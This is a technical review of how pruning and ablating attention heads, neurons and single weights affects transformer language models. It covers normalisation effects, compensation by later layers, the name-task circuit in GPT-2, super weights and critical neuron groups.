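Before a head or a feed-forward block reads the stream, the model normalises it. Llama uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector $x$ by its root mean square, $\sigma(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2}$, and then applies a learned weight to each coordinate. (GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates first.) Suppose zeroing the neuron changes the stream at the third token from $(3, 4)$ to $(-1.2, 4)$. Without the learned weights, the normalised vector goes from $(0.85, 1.13)$ to $(-0.41, 1.35)$. The second coordinate grows by a fifth, although the neuron never wrote to it.

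Suppose a later head at this token divides its attention between two names earlier in the text, and its score for the first name exceeds its score for the second by three times the first normalised coordinate. The first name gets 93% of the head's attention in the intact model, 92% after mean replacement, and 23% after zeroing. Zeroing shifts most of the head's attention to the wrong name, even though the head's own weights haven't changed.

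Normalisation has a second effect at the end of the network, where it can hide part of the damage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the change in the correct token's logit when nothing else responds to a removal:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

$S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after the removal, and $\mathrm{DE}$ is the direct effect, the amount the unit's output adds to the logit. Suppose a unit adds 0.5 to a logit of 12, and removing it shrinks the residual stream so that $S/S' = 1.02$. Rescaling raises the original logit by $0.02 \times 12 = 0.24$, and removing the unit's rescaled contribution lowers it by $1.02 \times 0.5 = 0.51$. The logit therefore falls by only 0.27, because normalisation amplifies the remaining outputs and offsets nearly half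 of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda tested how removing an attention head affects the normalisation factor in Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects. Zeroing the head shrank the factor on all of these tokens, and replacing the head's output with its mean shrank it on 98.75% of them. Across several models, they estimate that normalisation compensates for about 30% of a removed head's direct effect, but they treat this figure as a rough guide because it varies so much between tokens.

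### Repairing the shift

Mean replacement adds no computation when the model runs. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) points out that multiplying each removed neuron's average activation by its output vector and summing the results gives a constant vector. The block can add this vector as a bias and drop the neurons entirely. In the example above, the bias is $(4, 0)$.

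Llama's feed-forward blocks have no bias term, so An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, add one. Their compression method, FLAP, runs the model on sample texts and gives neuron $j$ the score

$$\mathrm{Var}(a_j)\,\lVert d_j\rVert^2$$

FLAP scores each neuron by the error that mean replacement leaves, as in the formula above. It standardises the scores within each layer and removes the neurons with the lowest scores, which a constant can replace most accurately. It applies the same idea to attention heads.

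Removing half of LLaMA-7B in this way raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 12.62 to 31.80. Wanda, a rival method that scores units by the size of their weights and inputs, reached 366.43 at the same pruning ratio when An and colleagues adapted it to remove whole units. With bias compensation and the same share removed from every layer, Wanda's type of score gave 84.79. Letting the share vary between layers lowered perplexity to 34.09, and switching to FLAP's score lowered it to 31.80. Compensation and how much is removed from each layer therefore seem to matter much more than the exact score. An and colleagues also tested FLAP with and without its bias term and found that the term helped more as they removed more of the model.

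Replacing removed neurons with their mean activations helps targeted pruning less than it helps FLAP. FLAP can choose neurons whose activations hardly vary, but removing a gender bias means targeting neurons whose activations differ between, say, "he" and "she". A constant cannot reproduce that difference, and losing it is intended for the target behaviour. Mean replacement still prevents the needless damage of shifting every token, but if the same neurons also carry other features, it removes those features too.

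*CORP* (2026) describes a more ambitious repair, which predicts the activations of the removed neurons, $x_P$, from those of the neurons that remain, $x_S$:

$$x_P \approx B x_S + c, \qquad c = \mu_P - B\mu_S$$

The vectors $\mu_P$ and $\mu_S$ hold the average activations. If $B$ is zero, $c$ equals $\mu_P$ and the method reduces to mean replacement. Otherwise, the method changes the remaining neurons' output weights so that those neurons reproduce part of the removed neurons' output. This is useful for compression but risky for targeted pruning, because the repair will restore the bias if the activity that carried it can be predicted from the remaining neurons.

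Averages also become outdated, because pruning one layer changes the inputs to the next. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) builds on FLAP and recalibrates during pruning to account for this cumulative effect.

Some repairs correct the overall scale of the stream instead of replacing particular neurons. Hu, Xu and Zhan (2026), in *Logits-Based Block Pruning with Affine Transformations for Large Language Models*, removed whole transformer layers from Llama-2-7B and found that the mean and variance of the final layer's output drifted further from the original as they removed more layers. They correct the output $x$ of each layer after a removed one with

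$$A(x) = \frac{\sigma}{\hat\sigma}\,(x - \hat\mu) + \mu$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation in the original model and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are those in the pruned one. The correction lowers perplexity. But all four are single numbers, so it can restore the general size of the signal without restoring any particular direction among the stream's 4,096 dimensions.

Pruning attention heads calls for this kind of repair as well. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, deleted the queries and keys of the top eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a quarter of its heads, so that each token in those layers received only its own value vector. They then multiplied each layer's result by the factor between 0 and 1 that gave the lowest perplexity. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell from 49.7% to 36.2%. Four other methods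 removed the same share of heads, including their value and output weights, and left accuracy at 2.6% or less. Those methods removed under 5% of the model's parameters and no feed-forward neurons, so careless head pruning can destabilise a model just as neuron pruning can.

### Later components compensate

Networks also make up for some damage without outside repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and recorded how later layers changed. A later attention layer often contributed more to the model's original top answer than it had before the replacement. They call this the Hydra effect.

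Feed-forward blocks compensated too. Late blocks normally lower the most likely token's logit, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was removed. In the middle of the network, the two forms of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda found the same tendency for single heads on general text, but it was much less regular. Later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes overcorrected, so that removing a head improved the prediction. Part of the compensation came from small sets of feed-forward neurons. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and that causes a later neuron to subtract $0.7x$, removing the head lowers the logit by only $0.3x$. On more than 40% of the tokens they examined in Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron in the last block made up for at least 10% of one late head's effect. But different neurons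 compensate on different text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

Compensation by neurons makes it harder to compare pruning heads with pruning neurons. Pruning heads leaves all the compensating neurons in place, which makes heads look safer to remove, while pruning neurons may remove some of those that would have compensated for the damage.

Later components also compensate for changes to single neurons. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the preference for the correct answer. When they moved these neurons' activations towards their values on the opposite statement, some later units that had opposed the correct answer began to support it. The later responses changed linearly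 with the size of the shift, and 68 of the 81 later units and directions tested had a slope reliably different from zero.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the later units always subtract a fixed share of the signal, and that an intervention reveals this subtraction rather than triggering it. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely. The straight lines are good evidence against a backup that activates at some threshold, but they come from one task and from units selected because their weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity. The two papers also disagree about normalisation, which explains at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. One likely reason for the disagreement is that deletion usually shrinks the residual stream, whereas swapping an activation for a natural value need not.

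Their way of measuring interventions also shows what is wrong with zeroing. Let $m$ be the midpoint of a neuron's activations on the true and false versions of a statement, and let $\Delta$ be its activation on the other version minus its activation on the current one. Setting the neuron to $v$ then amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its information about truth, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. Suppose the neuron's activation is 2.1 on a true statement and 1.9 on the false version. Zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of $\lambda = 2(2 - 0)/(-0.2) = -20$, which puts the activation twenty times as far from the midpoint as the false statement does. Zeroing therefore replaces the neuron's signal with an extreme version of "false" instead of removing it. Replacing the activation with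 2, the average over both versions, gives a dose of 0. The straight-line rule holds only between −1 and 1, so we can't use it to predict the effect of a dose of −20.

Larger models may compensate less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the recipient task that Haider and colleagues also studied. One sentence mentions Mary and John and breaks off as John hands someone a drink, so the model should continue with "Mary". The team removed heads that retrieve the correct name and split the resulting harm into

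$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $H$ is the fall in the logit gap between the two names and $D$ is what the removed heads had contributed directly. $R$ is the relief from heads that normally suppress the answer, $B$ is the net response of all other heads and feed-forward blocks, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation.

When Pythia models had the same direct loss of 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model made up for all of it and ended slightly better than before, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38 logits. Much of the difference comes from attention heads that lower the correct name's score. Before any damage, these heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the small model and only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had less suppression to reduce.

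These results concern one task, and the share restored depends on the setting. When the loss was somewhat larger, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model made up for only about a third of it, compared with the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found for whole attention layers in a model of similar size. But given the trend, a small model's tolerance for losing heads is not enough reason to assume they are safe to remove from a large one.

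Compensation also distorts localisation scores. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup head from an irrelevant one. The paper's method removes the main heads, then ranks the others by how much more damage their removal causes than it did in the intact model.

### An intact circuit that picks the wrong name

Faumi and Sumanathilaka used the same kind of sentence to trace what pruning does inside GPT-2. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had identified the circuit for this task, made up of 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice. "S-inhibition" heads use this to steer later heads away from John, and "name mover" heads then attend to Mary and copy that name to the output. "Negative name movers" make the copied name less likely, and "backup name movers" take over if the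 main ones fail.

They removed heads or neurons, either at random or by magnitude (the size of their weights), at three levels each. Besides the name task, they tested a year task like the one Haider and colleagues used, where the end year must be later than the start year. The table gives accuracy on both tasks and the average log-probability gap between the correct and the wrong name. I is the number of weights, calculated from GPT-2's dimensions.

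| Removed | Share | I (millions) | Perplexity | Name task: accuracy | Name task: gap | Year task: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 11.54 | 94.8% | 2.942 | 94.0% |
| Heads, by magnitude | 30% | 8.5 | 23.37 | 51.4% | 0.200 | 66.1% |
| Heads, by magnitude | 50% | 14.2 | 41.24 | 45.7% | −0.199 | 53.5% |
| Heads, by magnitude | 70% | 19.8 | 83.79 | 47.9% | −0.113 | 17.7% |
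| Heads, at random | 30% | 8.5 | 140.10 | 36.4% | −0.706 | 49.9% |
| Heads, at random | 50% | 14.2 | 140.65 | 31.0% | −0.593 | 1.0% |
| Heads, at random | 70% | 19.8 | 538.39 | 41.6% | −0.242 | 8.2% |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 30% | 17.0 | 74.61 | 17.7% | −2.475 | 0.2% |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 50% | 28.3 | 262.28 | 33.7% | −1.318 | 0.0% |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 70% | 39.6 | 18,934 | 42.2% | −0.692 | 0.0% |
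| Neurons, at random | 30% | 17.0 | 102.09 | 35.6% | −0.896 | 33.8% |
| Neurons, at random | 50% | 28.3 | 300.49 | 38.2% | −0.502 | 0.0% |
| Neurons, at random | 70% | 39.6 | 1,126 | 47.9% | −0.038 | 0.0% |

Zeroing 30% of the neurons by magnitude gave 17.7% accuracy. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong one. A gap of −2.475 corresponds to odds of about 12 to 1 in favour of the wrong name.

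All 26 circuit heads were still in place. One name mover gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one, and another gave 60% and 12%. Together, the name movers had added 3.576 to the gap in the intact model, but now they subtracted 1.102. They still copied a name, but their changed input directed them to the wrong one.

Perplexity was a poor predictor of accuracy on names. It was 74.6 for the neuron-pruned model and 140.1 for the model with 30% of its heads removed at random, yet the second model did better on names. Heavier neuron pruning brought accuracy back towards 50%, because it weakened the circuit's signal whether that signal favoured the right name or the wrong one.

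At 50%, removing heads by magnitude instead deleted the heads that write the answer, and accuracy fell to roughly chance. But random head removal also pushed accuracy well below chance, to 36.4% at the lowest level, and reversed the name movers' contribution. Faumi and Sumanathilaka infer that this reversal occurs whenever pruning damages what the name movers read but leaves the name movers in place. Removing either neurons or earlier heads can do this.

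The year task depends on different components. In the intact model, three late feed-forward blocks make the largest direct contributions, so removing neurons deletes the calculation. Zeroing 30% of neurons by magnitude reduced accuracy to 0.2%, compared with 66.1% after zeroing the same share of heads. Whether removing heads or neurons does more damage therefore depends partly on the behaviour being tested.

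### Small neurons or large ones?

The paper's explanation of the reversal conflicts with its method. According to the method section, magnitude pruning ranks all neurons in the model by the size of their input weights and removes those with the smallest. But the explanation depends on pruning removing the largest neurons, which supposedly encode names and positions. If the method section is correct, the experiment shows that neurons with small weights can matter a great deal, and the explanation fails.

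Another possibility is that magnitude pruning removed an unusually large number of neurons from the first feed-forward block. Random pruning took the same share of neurons from every layer, but magnitude pruning ranked neurons across the whole model. Neurons in the first block would be removed more often if they tend to have small input weights. The number removed from each layer would show whether this happened, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka don't report it.

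The first block is an especially bad place to prune in GPT-2. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that knocking out this block alone reverses the preference between the two names, while knocking out any other single block has little effect. Later heads seem to rely on it to identify the words. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), subtracting the original token embedding from the stream just after the first block slightly improved GPT-2's predictions, which suggests that the block's output had taken over the embedding's role. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) found that replacing the first block with a linear approximation was catastrophic in both GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 Medium, whereas most middle blocks in GPT-2 Medium could be replaced with less than a 3.5% increase in perplexity.

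Faumi and Sumanathilaka's measurements give this explanation some support. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the intact model's activations, to test how abnormal the pruned model's activations were. Near the start of the network, the autoencoder's relative error was 0.44 for the intact model, 0.69 after random removal of 30% of the neurons, and 155.87 after removal by magnitude. However, a broader measure of similarity to the intact model was still 0.946 out of 1 across the first four layers, so the early damage may be narrow.

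Comparing equal percentages also overstates the harm of removing neurons, because a given percentage of neurons holds about twice as many weights as the same percentage of heads. The paper says that zeroing 30% of the neurons removes "far fewer parameters" than zeroing 70% of the heads, but the figures are 17.0 million and 19.8 million. By weight, removing 30% of the neurons is equivalent to removing between 50% and 70% of the heads. Over that range, removing heads by magnitude gave perplexities from 41 to 84, compared with 75 for neurons. Removing heads at random gave 141 to 538, compared with 102 for neurons. Measured by perplexity, then, removing neurons is no more harmful than removing heads, and under random selection it looks less harmful. On the name task, removing heads still did less harm, since accuracy stayed above 45% when they were removed by magnitude.

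These results come from one small model, 300 name sentences and a single random seed, so each random condition was sampled only once. The experiment sets the removed neurons' activations to zero without any repair. Repeating it with the activations replaced by their mean values would show how much of the reversal comes from lost information and how much from shifting every token, as in the example with two names.

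The smallest cut in the GPT-2 study removed about 11,000 neurons, whereas Martra and colleagues zeroed at most 40 at a time in Llama-3.2-1B. The GPT-2 results show how removing many neurons can make an intact circuit push the output away from the right answer, but they don't show that removing a few dozen would do the same.

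## Single weights and small groups of neurons that a model cannot lose

Some of the damage from feed-forward pruning comes from a tiny number of weights, which *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls super weights. Setting one such weight to zero in a feed-forward output matrix of Llama-7B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211. It also lowered average accuracy on seven question sets from 70% to 35%, close to guessing. Keeping that weight and removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead gave a perplexity of 6.08 and an accuracy of 69%, even though some of those 7,000 were larger than the super weight.

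All the super weights Yu and colleagues found are in $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, where each entry connects one neuron to one coordinate of the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B, the super weight connects neuron 7,890 of layer 1 to coordinate 2,533, counting from 0. Deleting the neuron also deletes the super weight, because the weight is part of the neuron's output vector. Yu and colleagues list super weights for nine models. Phi-3-mini has the most, with six, but they belong to only two neurons. No model on the list has super weights in more than four neurons.

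### From the weight to the output

Each neuron adds its activation times one entry of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ to a given coordinate, and normally these thousands of terms are all small. At a super weight, the activation and the matrix entry are both unusually large, so one term dominates. For example, an activation of 200 and a weight of 2 would add 400 to the coordinate. If the other 11,007 neurons have activations of about 0.1 and weights of about 0.02, with random signs, their terms sum to about 0.2.

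A value this far above the rest is called a massive activation. It typically appears on the first token, always in the same coordinate and at about the same size, whatever the prompt. The residual stream then carries it through the later layers. Zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B shrank the massive activation by 75%.

Normalisation is one reason later layers could depend on the massive activation. If the other 4,095 coordinates have a size of about 1, a single value of 400 raises the root mean square to about 6.3. Normalisation then shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.16 and the large one to about 63, so later components receive almost the same vector at this token whatever the text is. Without the massive activation, the ordinary coordinates would be about six times as large after normalisation, and later layers would receive an input unlike any they received at this token in training.

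Attention heads often give this token, called an attention sink, a large share of their attention, although it carries little information. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is useful.

Studies disagree about whether super weights create the sinks. Yu and colleagues found that the sinks persisted after they removed super weights. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found the opposite in models that replace each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three of the 6,144 experts produce the massive activations. Removing those three eliminated them, and the attention sinks collapsed. The two results may be compatible, because zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B left a quarter of the massive activation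 in place. In the example above, that would reduce the activation from 400 to 100, still a hundred times the size of an ordinary coordinate, which may be enough to sustain a sink.

Removing the super weight shifts output probability towards common function words and punctuation. In Llama-7B, it roughly doubled the probability of "the" and multiplied that of a comma by ten. After the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

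The massive activation explains only part of the harm. When Yu and colleagues restored it while leaving the super weight at zero, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, but perplexity was still 721. The 42% may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. Without those two, the recovery is about 31%. The super weight also affects the same coordinate at every other token, and restoring one value doesn't repair that.

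### Finding super weights, and a replication

To find a super weight, Yu and colleagues run one prompt through the model and record the largest values entering and leaving $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ in each layer. If both spike in the same layer, the super weight is the one that connects the neuron where the input spikes to the coordinate where the output spikes. They set that weight to zero and repeat until the spikes fade.

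However, a spike only indicates a candidate super weight. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) applied the method to several mixture-of-experts models and found that some spikes disappeared when averaged over 100 varied prompts. Every model had candidates, but zeroing them made only Qwen3 incoherent. Its three super weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified.

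Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the deletion experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026). They deleted the weights at Yu and colleagues' coordinates in five models and the largest weights in $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ in five others. ARC-Easy is a set of four-choice science questions, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Chosen by | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
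|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | listed coordinates | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | listed coordinates | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | listed coordinates | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | listed coordinates | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | listed coordinates | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | size | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
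| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | size | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | size | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | size | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | size | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and about 4,400-fold in OLMo-7B, so the original finding holds up well. The lower half of the table is harder to interpret. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models, but they didn't look for activation spikes in the five models that did not collapse. Size alone is a poor guide to a weight's importance, because a large weight has little effect if its neuron barely activates. Those five models may have super weights that this search missed.

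OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy even though its perplexity rose enormously. Subramanian and colleagues score a question by checking which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability, so accuracy can stay the same when all four probabilities fall. Suppose the intact model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and each wrong one 0.1. If damage divides all four by 4,000, the right answer is still the most likely. But if the probability of each token in ordinary text falls by the same factor, perplexity rises 4,000-fold. Wesel saw a similar result in Qwen3, which scored above chance on multiple-choice questions while producing gibberish in conversation.

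This explains how accuracy can survive, but not why it survived in OLMo-7B and fell to chance in Mistral-7B. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that OLMo-7B's size protected it, yet Mistral-7B is about as large. They zeroed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for OLMo-7B, so its accuracy might have fallen further if they had zeroed all four.

Perplexity can also fail to reveal severe damage. Su and colleagues removed ten experts from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, but the average score on five reasoning and coding tests fell from 75.6% to 1.8%. In a perplexity test, the model receives the correct preceding text at every step, but when it reasons it has to build on its own output, so small errors can accumulate. Researchers who report only perplexity, or only multiple-choice accuracy, could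 therefore overlook a collapse.

### Small groups that fail together

A model may also survive the loss of any one unit but fail when it loses several at once. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for such groups in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to the input 100 times, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took 3 to 45 units.

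Most of these units were coordinates of a feed-forward block's output. Qin and colleagues call them neurons, but zeroing one removes a row of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, which holds one weight from every neuron in the block. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing four coordinates raised perplexity from 17.9 to 1.6 million. Zeroing any three of the four gave a perplexity of at most 24.9, and zeroing any one gave at most 18.5.

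Qin and colleagues found small critical groups of neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. In the replication, Subramanian and colleagues had seen no effect from removing the largest weights in the same Qwen model or in the base versions of the two Llama models.

Weakening a critical group can do much less damage than deleting it. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the activations of its seven critical units raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, while zeroing them raised it to 3.9 million. Reversing their sign raised it to 25.8. Normalisation may partly explain why reversing the sign did less damage than zeroing, since the root mean square depends on a coordinate's size, not its sign. However, Qin and colleagues report that "RMSNorm values" did not change after zeroing, though they don't make clear whether they measured the divisor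 or the normalised output.

In three small models, they also zeroed hidden neurons (through their gate or up values) and single output dimensions of the attention part, again starting with the top-ranked units. The table gives the resulting perplexity.

| Model | Intact | Top 10 neurons | Top 10 attention dimensions | Top 1,000 neurons | Top 1,000 attention dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18.2 | 40.3 | 18.2 | 43.1 | 109.3 |
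| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.9 | 73.6 | 17.9 | 307.4 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.5 | 16.5 | 13.5 | 497.6 | 14.8 |

A fourfold rise in perplexity from removing ten neurons would be a failure for targeted pruning, though Qin and colleagues describe the effect as mild, which it is compared with a perplexity in the millions. An appendix labels the same neuron figures as results of random removal, but this looks like a mistake. In a separate test, removing ten random neurons from Llama-3.2-1B left perplexity at 17.9, and removing 100 gave an average of 18.3. Removing 1,000 gave an average of 113 with a standard deviation of 191, so some random sets must have done far more damage than others.

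Zeroing five hidden neurons can make a model collapse completely. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, tested models that describe images. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they zeroed three neurons in layer 1 and two in layer 30, and perplexity on descriptions of dogs rose from 2.2 to 8,820. Zeroing five random neurons had a negligible effect.

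A second model, InstructBLIP, failed only after at least 1,200 neurons were removed, and Lu and colleagues conclude that it is more robust. But they ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation alone and InstructBLIP's by activation multiplied by gradient. The second method may have ranked the critical neurons lower, so the gap between 5 neurons for LLaVA and 1,200 for InstructBLIP could come from the method as much as from the models.

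The evidence on attention is thinner. None of these studies identified a single attention weight whose loss makes a model collapse, but Yu and colleagues' method couldn't have found one because it only examines $W_{\mathrm{down}}$. Qin and colleagues compared neurons with single attention dimensions, rather than whole heads, in three small models. Removing the top ten neurons did more damage than removing the top ten attention dimensions in all three, but when the top 1,000 were removed, attention dimensions did more damage in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Removing many heads together can ruin a model, as the worst of Dasu and colleagues' random sets did.

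### Weight-adjusted gradients

Super weights are rare, but a model can also collapse after losing a larger scattered set of weights. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, score each weight $\theta_i$ by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss $\ell$ (the model's error on a test example):

$$\mathrm{WAG}_i = -\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i}$$

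The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the weight were set to zero. For a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2, the score is 0.1. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the weight goes from its current value to zero.

Zeroing about 1,500 of the highest- or lowest-scoring weights in Llama-3.2-3B, or 0.5 per million, brought its results close to zero on most of four tests of coding, maths and common sense. Zeroing at most 2 weights per million, or about 8,000 in Qwen3-4B and 24,000 in Gemma3-12B, made those models collapse too. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size or gradient alone did much less damage.

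The lowest scores are negative, so the formula predicts that zeroing those weights would reduce the loss, but zeroing them also made the models collapse. The linear estimate evidently fails for such cuts, probably because full deletion is a large change and the weights interact. A pruning method that removes weights with negative scores could therefore destroy the model.

Most of the selected weights are in the last layers, whereas super weights are mostly in early ones, so the two searches seem to find different weak points. A set smaller than these 1,500 weights would be enough to make the model collapse. Qin and colleagues made the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model collapse by zeroing four output coordinates, although each coordinate involves thousands of weights. The scores cover all the weights in a layer, so we can't draw conclusions about feed-forward blocks specifically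 from this result.

### Would screening help?

Because so few neurons contain super weights, a small random cut will usually miss them. A random set of 40 neurons in Llama-2-7B has about a 1 in 8,800 chance of including neuron 7,890 of layer 1. A random 30% of the neurons has a 30% chance, and removing the whole feed-forward block of layer 1 always removes it. Large cuts could therefore look inherently destructive when part of the harm comes from one neuron.

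Whether a targeted cut removes a critical neuron depends on how the method scores neurons. A critical neuron has a very large activation on the first token, so a score based on average activation size could rank it near the top. Compression methods that keep high-scoring neurons would then protect it, while a targeted method that removes them would delete it. Scores that compare two kinds of text, such as Pochinkov and Schoots' ratio, are less likely to mark it for removal because its first-token activation is about the same in both.

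Mean replacement wouldn't make such a neuron safe to remove. If its activation is 200 on the first of 100 tokens and near zero on the rest, its average is about 2. Replacing every activation with 2 removes 99% of the spike and adds a false signal to the other 99 tokens.

A better precaution would be to identify critical neurons before pruning and exclude them. Researchers could look for activation spikes on varied prompts, then zero each candidate neuron to confirm that it matters. One search might be enough for a base model and its fine-tuned versions, since Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same coordinates after instruction tuning. Some newer models may have less need for this precaution. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes training penalties in LongCat-Flash that suppress both attention sinks and massive activations.

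No one appears to have tested such a screen in targeted pruning. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who removed 7,000 large weights but kept the super weight. This did little harm, but the weights were scattered rather than belonging to neurons chosen to change a behaviour. Datta and colleagues used their scores to protect weights during quantisation, which rounds weights to lower precision, a much milder change than deletion. Keeping the top-scoring 5% or 10% of weight groups at higher precision gave Llama-3.2-3B an average coding score of 35.2%, compared with 29.2% when they chose the groups at random.

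Screening neurons one at a time would also miss groups like the four coordinates in Llama-3.2-1B, so researchers would still have to delete the whole planned set together and check both perplexity and freely generated text. Even then, the screen would prevent only sudden collapse, not the gradual damage that spreads through the residual stream.

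## Whole layers and slices of layers: which part tolerates pruning

The evidence that feed-forward blocks are fragile usually comes from compression studies that remove whole blocks. In studies that remove a share of the heads or neurons from every layer, the heads are often the fragile part. These results need not conflict, because the studies prune the model in different ways.

### Removing whole layers

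*What Matters in Transformers?* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) removed either the attention part or the feed-forward block of chosen layers, without retraining. It measured average accuracy on eight multiple-choice or yes-or-no tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

To decide what to remove, they compared the residual stream before and after each part. If $X$ is the stream going in and $Y$ is the stream coming out, with the part's output added, the part's score is

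$$S = 1 - \frac{X \cdot Y}{\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert Y\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Suppose the stream is $(10, 0)$ and a block adds $(0, 1)$. The cosine is $10/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.995$, so the score is about 0.005 and the block looks unimportant. He and colleagues averaged the scores over sample texts and removed the parts with the lowest averages.

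The table gives their results for three models, with parameter counts calculated from the models' dimensions.

| Model | Removed | Share of that part | Parameters removed (billions) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | nothing | 0% | 0 | 70.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 8 attention parts | 25% | 0.34 | 69.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 12 attention parts | 38% | 0.50 | 67.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 feed-forward blocks | 13% | 0.70 | 66.9% |
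| Mistral 7B | 8 feed-forward blocks | 25% | 1.41 | 53.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | nothing | 0% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 8 attention parts | 20% | 0.84 | 68.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 16 attention parts | 40% | 1.68 | 66.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 feed-forward blocks | 10% | 0.85 | 66.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 8 feed-forward blocks | 20% | 1.70 | 61.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | nothing | 0% | 0 | 73.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 32 attention parts | 40% | 4.83 | 73.8% |
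| Llama-2-70B | 40 attention parts | 50% | 6.04 | 71.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 8 feed-forward blocks | 10% | 5.64 | 72.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 16 feed-forward blocks | 20% | 11.27 | 65.9% |

Removing feed-forward blocks clearly does more damage than removing the same number of attention layers. Random guessing would average 37.5% on these tests. Removing eight feed-forward blocks cut Mistral's lead over guessing by about half, while removing eight attention layers barely reduced it.

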